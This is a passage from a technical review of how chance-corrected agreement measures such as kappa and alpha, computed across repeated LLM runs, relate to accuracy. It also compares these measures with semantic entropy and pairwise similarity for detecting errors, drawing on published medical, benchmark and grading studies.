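The largest experiment used gpt-3.5-turbo, which is now several generations old. In *Is There No Such Thing As A Bad Question?*, Watson, Cho and Srishankar (2024) wanted to train a classifier, HalluciBot, to predict from a question alone whether the model would answer it wrongly. For training data, they collected six answers at temperature 1 to each of about 370,000 questions from 13 datasets. They did this in two ways. In one, the model answered the original wording six times. In the other, it first reworded the question in five ways, then answered each of the six wordings once.

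| Questions | Kappa, same wording | Kappa, reworded | Commonest answer right, same wording | Commonest answer right, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a passage containing the answer | 0.904 | 0.753 | 90.3% | 91.0% |
| Multiple choice | 0.755 | 0.619 | 75.8% | 76.8% |
| Open | 0.802 | 0.691 | 56.7% | 53.9% |
| All | 0.815 | 0.690 | 68.7% | 67.4% |

Rewording lowered kappa by 0.125 but lowered the accuracy of the most common answer by only 1.3 percentage points, so agreement can change a lot with little change in accuracy.

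The extra disagreement fell mostly on questions that the model had been getting right. The share of questions with six right answers dropped from 56.4% to 44.3%, while the share with no right answer fell only from 21.7% to 20.6%. Disagreement on questions that the model usually answers correctly causes false alarms in a detector. Rewording could still help if it also made the wrong answers vary more on the fifth of questions with no right answer, but Watson and colleagues did not report agreement separately for those questions.

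Some rewordings also changed the question's meaning. For example, a question about which organisms break down decaying plants in moist forests became one about the type of forest where such organisms live. Correct answers to the two questions would count as a disagreement.

The question type with the higher kappa had the lower accuracy. With the original wording, kappa was 0.802 for open questions and 0.755 for multiple choice, but a single answer was right 56.2% of the time on open questions and 74.0% of the time on multiple choice. All six answers were wrong on 32.6% of the open questions and 12.0% of the multiple-choice ones. Among the reworded questions, the contrast between individual datasets is larger. Kappa was 0.43 on the yes/no questions of BoolQ, where the most common answer was right 71% of the time, and 0.66 on SQuADv2 without its passages, where the most common answer was right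 32% of the time.

But the kappas for open and multiple-choice questions are not fully comparable. Watson and colleagues' formula pools answers that have the same position in each question's list of possible answers. For open questions, those answers are unrelated, and pooling them can change kappa drastically, as in the earlier example of numbered meaning groups.

The multiple-choice datasets allow a fairer test of the correction, because raw agreement can be recovered from another agreement index in the same table. With rewording, raw agreement was 0.73 on BoolQ and 0.72 on MMLU, which has four options per question. The most common answer was right on 71% of BoolQ questions and 67% of MMLU questions. But kappa was 0.43 for BoolQ and 0.61 for MMLU, because yes/no answers match more often by chance. The correction therefore gave BoolQ the lower score, although the model was slightly more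 accurate on it.

Eight of the multiple-choice datasets have an essentially fixed number of options. Across the largest part of each, raw agreement has a rank correlation of 0.93 with the accuracy of the most common answer, and kappa has a rank correlation of 0.90. Both measures track accuracy closely at the dataset level, and the difference between them is not meaningful with only eight datasets.

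### Repeated runs on medical questions

Medical researchers often report kappa across runs alongside accuracy. In *Consistency in causal reasoning for large language models*, Prosperi, Rancati and colleagues (2026) asked seven models 60 yes/no questions about HIV drugs, their interactions and their side effects. Each model answered every question five times, and some did so on two platforms. The researchers used a version of Fleiss' kappa that keeps separate label frequencies for each run and added "uncertain" as a third label.

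Kappa across runs ranged from 0.32 to 0.96. Llama 3.3 70B had the highest value when a script submitted the questions one at a time, but this setup also had the lowest agreement with the reference answers (kappa 0.15). When the researchers submitted the questions in groups through a chat platform, Llama was less consistent across runs but had the highest agreement with the reference answers (kappa 0.41). In every run, the scripted version answered "yes" to 80% of the questions about the effect of starting a drug whose reference answer was "yes", and to 80% of those whose reference answer was "no".

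Attaching a medical document to each question lowered Llama's kappa across runs from 0.96 to 0.78, while Llama's agreement with the reference hardly changed (0.15 to 0.18). Rewording the questions also had a large effect on consistency and little effect on accuracy.

These figures are a poor measure of correctness, though, because GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 had written the reference answers themselves. Six clinical and pharmacy experts rated the questions, answers and explanations 3.4 out of 5 on average, and one pointed out a wrong answer. Prosperi and colleagues say their results should be read as evidence of consistency, not correctness.

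*AI in Hand and Wrist Radiography* (Güler, Kraus and colleagues, 2026) uses a better reference standard and more recent models. Five models each classified X-rays from 50 cases of broken wrists, five times per case. All six authors, most of them hand surgeons, had agreed on the correct classifications, which included whether the fracture reached the joint and whether the bone was displaced.

| Model | Joint: kappa | Joint: accuracy | Displacement: kappa | Displacement: accuracy |
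|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.78 | 52.4% | 0.65 | 70.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.55 | 54.8% | 0.40 | 69.6% |
| ChatGPT 5.3 | 0.38 | 55.6% | 0.44 | 65.2% |
| ERNIE 5.0 | 0.15 | 51.6% | 0.15 | 52.0% |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.08 | 53.6% | 0.09 | 34.8% |

On displacement, the more consistent models were generally more accurate. On the joint question, kappa ranged from 0.08 to 0.78, but every model scored below the 62% accuracy it would have achieved by always giving the more common answer. Differences in kappa on that question therefore reflected how consistently the models repeated their guesses.

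The prevalence problem affects kappa here too. Every wrist was fractured, and Gemini 3.1 Pro detected the fracture in 249 of 250 attempts, yet its kappa for this task was about zero. Güler and colleagues recognized this artefact and used kappa only to describe consistency.

Other studies mostly confirm that kappa across runs depends on the model and the difficulty of the questions. In *Comparative performance of GPT-4, GPT-o3, GPT-5, Gemini-3-Flash, and DeepSeek-R1 in ophthalmology*, kappa over three runs was 0.97 for GPT-o3 but 0.67 for GPT-5. Kappa also fell from 0.89 at the easiest level reported to 0.80 at the hardest. Among the three model judges that Haldar and Hockenmaier tested, those with higher alpha were also more accurate.

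Some studies ask questions that have no correct answers, so their consistency results can't be checked against accuracy. Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, gave five models 60 ethical dilemmas three times each at temperature 0. Kappa was between 0.80 and 1.00 across runs of the same model, but only 0.55 across the five models. Llama 3 8B never changed an answer between runs, but it approved the proposed action in 17% of its answers, compared with 39% to 44% for the other models.

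*Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) is one of the few studies to use Krippendorff's alpha for ordered scales. Three models each answered two survey questions ten times as each of 340 respondents. Alpha ranged from 0.60 to 0.98 and was always within 0.01 of an intraclass correlation, which is consistent with interpreting alpha as a share of variance. The paper describes these values as measures of consistency, not of agreement with the respondents' own answers.

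Not all published kappas are plausible. *Performance of large language models in neonatal resuscitation assessments versus healthcare providers* reports that DeepSeek scored 71.4%, 85.7% and 76.2% in three attempts at the same quizzes. Any two of these scores differ by 9.5 percentage points on average, so the answers must have differed on at least 9.5% of the questions on average. Raw agreement was therefore at most 0.905. Kappa can never exceed raw agreement, but the paper reports a kappa of 0.953. Either the kappa or one of the scores is wrong, or the researchers calculated kappa from something other than the answers they marked.

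### What happens to single answers

A model's exam score can stay nearly constant even when many of its answers change. *Performance of large language models* tested GPT-3.5 five times on a 335-question radiation and cancer biology exam. The model got between 201 and 208 questions right each time, but changed between 21% and 33% of its answers from one attempt to the next. The score stayed stable because gains on some questions offset losses on others.

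*Accuracy and reliability of Manus, ChatGPT, and Claude in case-based dental diagnosis* has the most useful data on single answers. It cross-tabulates right and wrong answers given to 117 cases on two occasions.

| System | Kappa | Right at first, then right again | Wrong at first, then wrong again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 0.78 | 105 of 106 | 8 of 11 |
| ChatGPT | 0.56 | 79 of 87 | 19 of 30 |
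| Claude | 0.71 | 105 of 107 | 7 of 10 |

Together, the systems repeated 96% of their right answers but were wrong again on 67% of the cases they had got wrong. Wrong answers were therefore much less stable, as the theory of confabulation predicts, although most were followed by another error.

These counts give a range for how well disagreement between runs would detect errors, assuming that each case has only one correct diagnosis. A detector that flags a diagnosis whenever a second run gives a different one would catch at least 17 of the 51 initial errors, because a change from wrong to right always involves a different diagnosis. It would also flag 11 of the 300 right answers. Its AUROC would therefore be at least 0.65, and as high as 0.98 if the systems gave two different wrong diagnoses in every case they missed twice. The actual value depends on how often the second run repeated the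 same wrong diagnosis, which can't be determined from a table of right and wrong answers.

The X-ray study allows a similar calculation for errors repeated in every run. With two labels, chance agreement is at least 0.5, so Claude's kappa of 0.78 on the joint question implies raw agreement of at least 0.89. Claude can therefore have given mixed answers on at most 13 of the 50 cases, and these can account for at most 52 of its 119 wrong answers. The rest mean Claude was wrong in all five runs on at least 14 cases, and no score based on agreement between those runs could have flagged them.

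Changing the prompt sometimes exposes an error of this kind. In the neonatal study, DeepSeek gave a wrong answer in all three runs to an English question about the volume of fluid used to flush in a dose of epinephrine, but was right in all three runs when the same question was in Chinese. Agreement was perfect in each language, so only comparing the two languages would have revealed a problem.

*Accuracy and response repeatability of three large language models* reports the share of 60 dentistry questions that a model answered identically in all nine sessions and the share that it answered correctly in all nine. If each question has one correct option, subtracting the second share from the first gives the share that the model answered with the same wrong option every time.

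Even data on single answers can mislead if the answer key is unreliable. One of the HIV questions asked whether starting the statin atorvastatin would increase the risk of muscle disease in a patient with a history of it. The reference answer was "no", because atorvastatin does not interact with the patient's HIV drug. But 47 of 50 runs across models and platforms answered "yes", and several experts pointed out that atorvastatin carries this risk by itself. Scoring against the key would have counted these matching answers as confident errors.

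Disagreement may also have causes other than a model's ignorance. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had 13 models and three human coders classify texts from 14 political science studies. The models disagreed with one another most on the texts that also divided the human coders, and clearer coding rules increased agreement among the coders and between coders and models. The study compared different models, not repeated runs of one, but ambiguous texts could also make a single model's answers vary. The researchers recommend that people review both such texts and the coding rules, since these texts may have no single correct label.

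## How agreement measures and semantic entropy compare at detecting errors

No published experiment appears to have calculated Fleiss' kappa, Krippendorff's alpha or another chance-corrected coefficient for each question and compared it with semantic entropy on the same answers. Much of the outcome is still predictable, because a corrected score ranks questions exactly as raw agreement does when every question in a benchmark has the same number of samples and the same baseline. A published AUROC for pairwise dispersion is then also the AUROC of kappa or alpha on the same labels or distances. Several studies have compared dispersion with semantic entropy and found that the two perform almost equally well.

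### Pairwise similarity against semantic entropy

The closest comparison is in *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, which tests six models with 2 to 13 billion parameters on five question-answering datasets. The researchers drew ten samples per question at temperature 1, then drew another answer at temperature 0.1 and marked it right or wrong. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the five datasets. Pairwise similarity is the mean similarity between samples according to an entailment model, so it ranks questions the same way as dispersion with graded distances.

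| Model | Semantic entropy (counts) | Pairwise similarity | Number of meaning groups | The paper's own score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.81 |

The error-detection scores of entropy and pairwise similarity never differ by more than 0.01. Even counting the groups, regardless of how many samples each contains, does about as well.

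The paper's own score is higher for every model. For each sample, it sums exp(s/τ) over all the samples, where s is the word overlap between two answers and τ is a constant. It then averages the logarithms of these sums and negates the average. A small τ gives most weight to each answer's nearest neighbours. When τ is large, exp(s/τ) is close to 1 + s/τ, and the score ranks questions almost exactly as the plain average of word overlap does.

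That makes another of the paper's results puzzling. With τ = 100, the new score still reached 0.83 for both Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3-mini, while an older baseline that averages word overlap directly scored 0.79 and 0.75 on the same datasets. The two calculations should produce nearly the same ranking, so the gain probably comes from something other than the formula, such as how the two programs prepared the texts.

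Using token probabilities also makes little difference. In *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026), the likelihood-based and count-based versions of semantic entropy differ by at most 0.013 for Falcon 7B on five datasets, which is less than the standard deviations of 0.02 to 0.04. The count-based version did better on the arithmetic problems in SVAMP.

*The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* (Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) tested pairwise similarity but did not compare it with semantic entropy. The study drew 30 samples per question, five at each of six temperatures from 0.25 to 1.5, and scored each answer by its average word overlap with the others. The AUROC was 0.82 on CoQA, which has conversational questions, 0.80 on TriviaQA, and 0.74 on Spider, where the model writes database queries. Using a geometric mean instead of an arithmetic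 mean raised the AUROC to 0.85 on CoQA and 0.76 on Spider, and left it at 0.80 on TriviaQA.

One of their baselines, based on how far each answer lies from the centre of the group, has AUROCs of only 0.18, 0.20 and 0.31 on the same three datasets. An AUROC far below 0.5 means a score separates right from wrong answers well but in the wrong direction. Reversing this baseline's score would give AUROCs of 0.82, 0.80 and 0.69, which match those of the average-overlap score on two of the three datasets. The advantage over this baseline may therefore be mostly due to a reversed sign.

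Bouchard and Chauhan (2025) made a broader comparison in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*. They took 1,000 questions from each of six benchmarks and had GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro each give one original answer and 15 comparison answers per question. Semantic entropy had the highest AUROC of the sample-based scores on SVAMP, at 0.88 for Gemini. When they chose a threshold for each score and measured F1, semantic entropy was the best sample-based score on four benchmarks. On the other two, the best was the average probability that a comparison answer does not contradict the original. The order of the remaining scores changed considerably between benchmarks.

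Scores that compare each sample with the original answer contain information that entropy and dispersion lack, because a score for the whole question cannot identify which answer is the odd one out. Suppose all 15 comparison answers agree with each other but not with the original. The share that matches the original is 0, a clear warning. Entropy is calculated from all 16 answers, and their 15/1 split gives a confidence of 0.92 on Bouchard and Chauhan's scale from 0 to 1. Raw agreement is 0.875, and kappa would also be high if the baseline were low.

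McCabe and colleagues ranked ten methods on five models and four datasets, using ten samples per question. For each combination of model and dataset, they matched methods against each other, counted the one with the higher AUROC as the winner, and fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the results. The model gives each method a strength, and the probability that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two. Their corrected estimate of entropy beat the plain version. Two estimates of the *number* of meanings, including those missing from the samples, ranked above all but one of the other methods that use only the text of the answers.

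A Bradley–Terry ranking reflects how often one method beats another, but not by how much. If only the measured AUROCs are used, a method that is better by 0.002 on every dataset wins every match. To account for this, McCabe and colleagues also replayed each match 100 times with AUROCs drawn at random from their confidence intervals, so that a method with a tiny lead wins only slightly more than half the time.

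### Tied scores

All these formulas perform alike partly because they give many questions the same score. When all the samples for a question agree, the dispersion is 0, the entropy is 0 and kappa is 1, whatever the answer is. This happens often when the model is peaked on a question, meaning that it gives one answer nearly all of the probability. If that answer has probability 0.95, ten samples will all match about 60% of the time, and at 0.99 they will all match about 90% of the time.

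The AUROC counts a tie as half. Let u_w be the share of wrong answers whose samples are unanimous, and u_r the same share for right answers. If a score treats unanimity as the safest result, every pair of one right and one wrong answer falls into one of four cases:

- If both are unanimous, the pair counts as half.
- If only the right answer is unanimous, the pair counts as 1.
- If only the wrong answer is unanimous, the pair counts as 0.
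- If neither is unanimous, the result depends on the formula.

The choice of formula can therefore affect only a fraction (1 − u_w)(1 − u_r) of the pairs, and the AUROC cannot exceed 1 − u_w + u_w u_r/2.

| Right answers with unanimous samples | Wrong answers with unanimous samples | Lowest possible AUROC | Highest possible AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.475 | 0.925 |
| 90% | 50% | 0.675 | 0.725 |
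| 95% | 80% | 0.570 | 0.580 |

The choice of formula matters a great deal in the first row. In the last row, the best and worst formulas differ by 0.01, and neither is much use for detecting errors. Better models may move from the first row towards the last if their answer distributions become more peaked and they repeat most of their remaining errors across samples.

TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, already comes close to this. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.58 for semantic entropy with five samples at temperature 0.7. Samples hardly varied for either right or wrong answers, with mean entropies of 0.060 and 0.115 out of a maximum of 1.61 for five samples. Classifiers trained on the models' internal states reached AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.92, so the models held information about correctness that their repeated answers did not show.

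Raising the temperature breaks some ties, but it can also make correct answers vary more. The score proposed in *Beyond Semantic Entropy* had an AUROC of 0.79 for Llama 3.1 8B on SQuAD with ten samples at temperature 1. It fell to 0.75 at temperature 0.5 and to 0.72 at temperature 2. With 20 samples, the AUROC was unchanged at the two lower temperatures but rose to 0.76 at temperature 2. Temperature thus mattered more than the choice between entropy and dispersion.

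Graded similarity can also distinguish between questions on which all the samples agree. One estimate that ranked well in McCabe and colleagues' tests uses the entailment model's probabilities as well as its yes/no outputs. If all ten samples fall into one group, a plain count of meanings is 1, but the graded estimate rises above 1 when the entailment model assigns a lower probability to the answers being equivalent. Some of the estimate's success may therefore come from breaking ties rather than from estimating unseen meanings more accurately.

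### Reasoning models and stated confidence

Ties are most common when samples are few, and reasoning models make samples expensive because each one includes a long chain of thought. With two samples, which either match or differ, the AUROC of agreement is

0.5 + (d_w − d_r)/2,

where d_w and d_r are the shares of wrong and right answers for which the two samples differ. The average of 0.67 that Del and colleagues found for science and engineering questions means that samples differed about 33 percentage points more often for wrong answers than for right ones.

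Del and colleagues also prompted the models (gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and a distilled DeepSeek-R1 with 8 billion parameters) to give a numerical confidence with each answer. They averaged this confidence over the samples that gave the majority answer. They also computed a combined score, the mean of stated confidence and the share of samples that gave that answer.

| Questions | Samples | Agreement | Stated confidence | Combined |
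|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 2 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| Mathematics | 8 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Science and engineering | 2 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Science and engineering | 8 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Humanities and other subjects | 2 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Humanities and other subjects | 8 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.77 |

A score that combines agreement and stated confidence from two samples detects errors better than either signal alone from eight samples in all three groups. Stated confidence can differ between two questions even when the samples for each question all agree, and agreement can reveal conflicting answers that were given with high stated confidence.

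On average, agreement lagged behind stated confidence at every sample size tested, but the paper's description of this lag does not hold for every task. With eight samples, agreement did better on four of the 17 tasks. Its lead was less than 0.01 on physics and engineering, 0.07 on law, and 0.08 on the AIME mathematics competition, although AIME supplied only 60 problems.

In a test with gpt-oss-20b, agreement was also less informative when the model reasoned at length than when it reasoned briefly, with the total number of tokens held equal. This may be because a model that reasons at length considers and rejects alternatives within a single run, so fewer of them appear as final answers and the samples concentrate more on one answer.

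### Beam search in place of random samples

Beam search extends several partial answers at once and keeps the most probable ones at each step, so the finished answers are all different strings, though they may share a meaning. The method in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Beam Search Sampling and Semantic Consistency Analysis* groups these answers by meaning and combines their similarity with token probabilities. On TruthfulQA, it reached an AUROC of 0.81 with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

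The 0.81 is well above the 0.58 for semantic entropy on the same dataset, but it covers only cases in which beam search produced more than one answer. When beam search produced a single answer, the model checked that answer through a procedure called chain of verification, which had an accuracy of 0.71. The single-answer cases are the ones that produce ties in a sampling method, so leaving them out makes the task easier.

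Agreement coefficients also lose their usual meaning with beam search, because it selects the most probable strings instead of drawing at random. An answer with many possible wordings may fill most of the beam even if a single short answer is more probable than all of them together, so a coefficient would have to weight each answer by its probability.

### A trained detector as an estimate of the ceiling

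In *Verify when Uncertain*, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) estimated how much any new formula could gain. They drew ten samples per question at temperature 1 and used an entailment model to fill a ten-by-ten table with the probability that each answer entails each of the others. Most existing scores, including pairwise dispersion, semantic entropy and kernel language entropy, are calculated from this table.

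They then trained a small neural network to predict from the table whether the model's answer was wrong. The training data included the correct verdicts, so the network could learn any pattern in the table that predicts errors. Its AUROC on new samples is an estimate of the best result that any formula could achieve with the same information.

The tests covered Llama 2 13B, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B on SQuAD and TriviaQA. In all six combinations of model and dataset, the best existing score came very close to the trained network's performance. The best score varied between combinations, but dispersion, kernel language entropy and a score based on the table's eigenvalues consistently performed well. Dispersion is the simplest of the three because it requires only an average.

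The same limit applies to counts. Ten samples can split into groups in 42 ways, from all alike to all different, so any formula that uses only the counts amounts to a ranking of these 42 splits. The best ranking orders them by how much more often each occurs with wrong answers than with right ones. Entropy and dispersion already agree on most of that order, and a new coefficient can improve on them only by rearranging the splits they put in the wrong order.

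The estimated ceiling may be too low, because a two-layer network trained on a limited number of questions can miss patterns. The comparison also favours existing methods, because Xue and colleagues tried several with various settings and compared the network with the best one in each case. Someone who had to choose a method in advance would usually do slightly worse.

The ceiling also applies only to scores that use just the information in the table. A chance-corrected score could in principle exceed it by using a baseline that depends on whether the question is yes/no or open, which the table does not show. It could hardly do so on SQuAD or TriviaQA, where nearly all the questions are open and chance agreement is close to zero. A benchmark that mixes formats might allow a larger improvement, but Xue and colleagues did not test one. Bouchard and Chauhan used several formats but scored each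 benchmark separately, which removes most of the differences that a chance correction could use.

Adding samples from a second model improves error detection beyond what one model's samples allow. When Xue and colleagues compared the first model's samples with those of Llama 3 70B, the AUROC rose by up to 0.10 on SQuAD and TriviaQA and by 0.07 on Natural Questions, averaged over the models tested. Even a weaker second model helped. A weighted average of dispersion within the first model and dispersion between the two models did almost as well as a network trained on both sets of comparisons, so the improvement again came from the new samples.

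To save computation, they also tested a procedure that uses the second model only when dispersion is neither very low nor very high. Keeping 95% of the gain required using it on 72% to 87% of questions, depending on the dataset, so the saving was modest. One likely reason is that confidently repeated errors have very low dispersion, so skipping questions with very low dispersion leaves those errors unchecked.

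### Graders that disagree about which answers are wrong

All of these AUROCs also depend on how researchers decide which answers are wrong. They usually compare each answer with a reference by word overlap, or ask another language model to judge it, rather than read thousands of answers themselves.

Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, found that these graders disagree substantially and that the ranking of uncertainty scores depends on the grader. They used the average of several model judges as a reference, then looked for the grader most favorable to each score. The table shows the share of test settings in which each score ranked among the top three.

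| Score | Average of several judges | Most favourable grader |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 13% | 33% |
| Semantic entropy, adjusted for length | 56% | 67% |
| Lowest token probability | 13% | 50% |
| Length of the answer | 31% | 56% |

Someone promoting almost any of these scores could therefore choose a grader that makes it look better. Even with the more careful grading, answer length alone ranked in the top three in nearly a third of settings.

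Systematic grading errors are a more serious problem than random ones. With enough questions, random errors leave the ranking of the methods unchanged, but systematic errors can change it because a grader may tend to make mistakes on the same answers that one score flags.

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, identified a systematic error of this kind. One person marked 900 answers from three models to questions from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and TruthfulQA, and a second person independently marked 300 of them. Cohen's kappa between the two was 0.81. Because the labels were evenly balanced, this implies that they disagreed on about one answer in ten.

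The researchers then gave seven language models the same task with different instructions. One version told the judge to check whether the reference supported the answer, and another told it to look for false or contradictory claims without penalizing correct information that the reference lacks. On 300 answers from Mistral 7B, GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 144 and missed no errors under the first instructions, and its kappa with the human labels was 0.02. Under the second, it wrongly flagged 40 and missed 17, and kappa rose to 0.62. Claude Opus 4.7 changed much less, with kappas of 0.69 and 0.71 on the same answers. Word overlap with the reference did worse than either model under the better instructions, with kappas of 0.35 to 0.47 across the three answering models.

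Kappa suits this comparison because the human and the judge are distinct raters. Valjakka and colleagues also report false alarms and missed errors separately, since a single coefficient cannot show which mistake the judge makes more often.

Most of the false alarms came from answers that added true details to a short reference. When the researchers removed the additions, the rate of false alarms fell from 53% to 23%. A grader with this bias marks longer answers wrong more often. Longer answers also tend to fall into more meaning groups. *Beyond Semantic Entropy* reports a rank correlation of 0.83 between the average length of Llama 3.1 8B's answers on SQuAD and the number of groups. A score that rises with the number of groups can therefore get credit for detecting errors when it has only flagged long, correct answers. The same bias could partly explain why length does so well as an uncertainty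 score.

Valjakka and colleagues compared graders, not detectors, so the size of this effect on published AUROCs is unknown. But they classify the usual method of grading short answers, including the version Farquhar and colleagues used, as a test of whether the answer matches the reference. Many later comparisons with semantic entropy adopted the same method.

### Which differences exceed the noise

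Xue and colleagues used test sets of 400 questions. At that size, if half the answers are wrong, an AUROC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.022 from the choice of questions alone. Grading adds more uncertainty. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that the standard deviation of an AUROC could reach 0.04 with a single model judge. Using four different judges roughly halved it, and using more than about ten reduced it little further.

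These figures overstate the noise in a comparison between two methods, because both methods use the same questions and labels, so an unlucky set of labels lowers both AUROCs. If each AUROC has a standard deviation of 0.04 and their correlation is 0.9, the difference between them has a standard deviation of only 0.018. The correlation is probably even higher for scores as similar as entropy and dispersion. A proper test would recalculate the difference many times on resampled questions and with different graders. McCabe and colleagues draw each method's AUROC separately in their simulated matches, which ignores this correlation and makes small differences look less certain than they are.

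Even with this allowance, the differences of 0.01 or less between count-based entropy and pairwise similarity are too small to justify choosing one over the other. The gains of 0.01 to 0.04 from the score in *Beyond Semantic Entropy* are consistent across models and may well be real, but their cause is uncertain because the results for word overlap contradict each other.

Comparisons between separate studies are much less reliable. For Llama 2 13B, *Beyond Semantic Entropy* reports an average AUROC of 0.78 for semantic entropy, whereas *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) reports 0.48 to 0.59 on four tasks with the chat version of the model. Semantic density, which measures how closely the other samples cluster around an answer, scored 0.75 on one of those tasks, compared with 0.59 for semantic entropy, but only 0.33 on another, compared with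 0.51. Differences in tasks, prompts and grading can affect AUROC more than the choice of formula does, so an AUROC from one paper is a poor benchmark for a new coefficient in another.

The gains of 0.07 to 0.10 from a second model are large enough to be convincing, especially since Hamidieh and colleagues found similar gains with different models and tasks. The gain from stated confidence is also convincing. Del and colleagues raised the AUROC by 0.12 to 0.14 when they added it to agreement between two samples. Their questions were multiple-choice or had numerical answers, so scoring them didn't require judging whether two sentences mean the same thing.

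Questions of this type would also suit the missing test of kappa. Del and colleagues calculated AUROC within each task. Pooling the tasks would mix four-option science questions with competition problems that have a thousand possible answers, and chance correction could then change the ranking. Every formula would use the same samples, and an answer key would show which answers are wrong.
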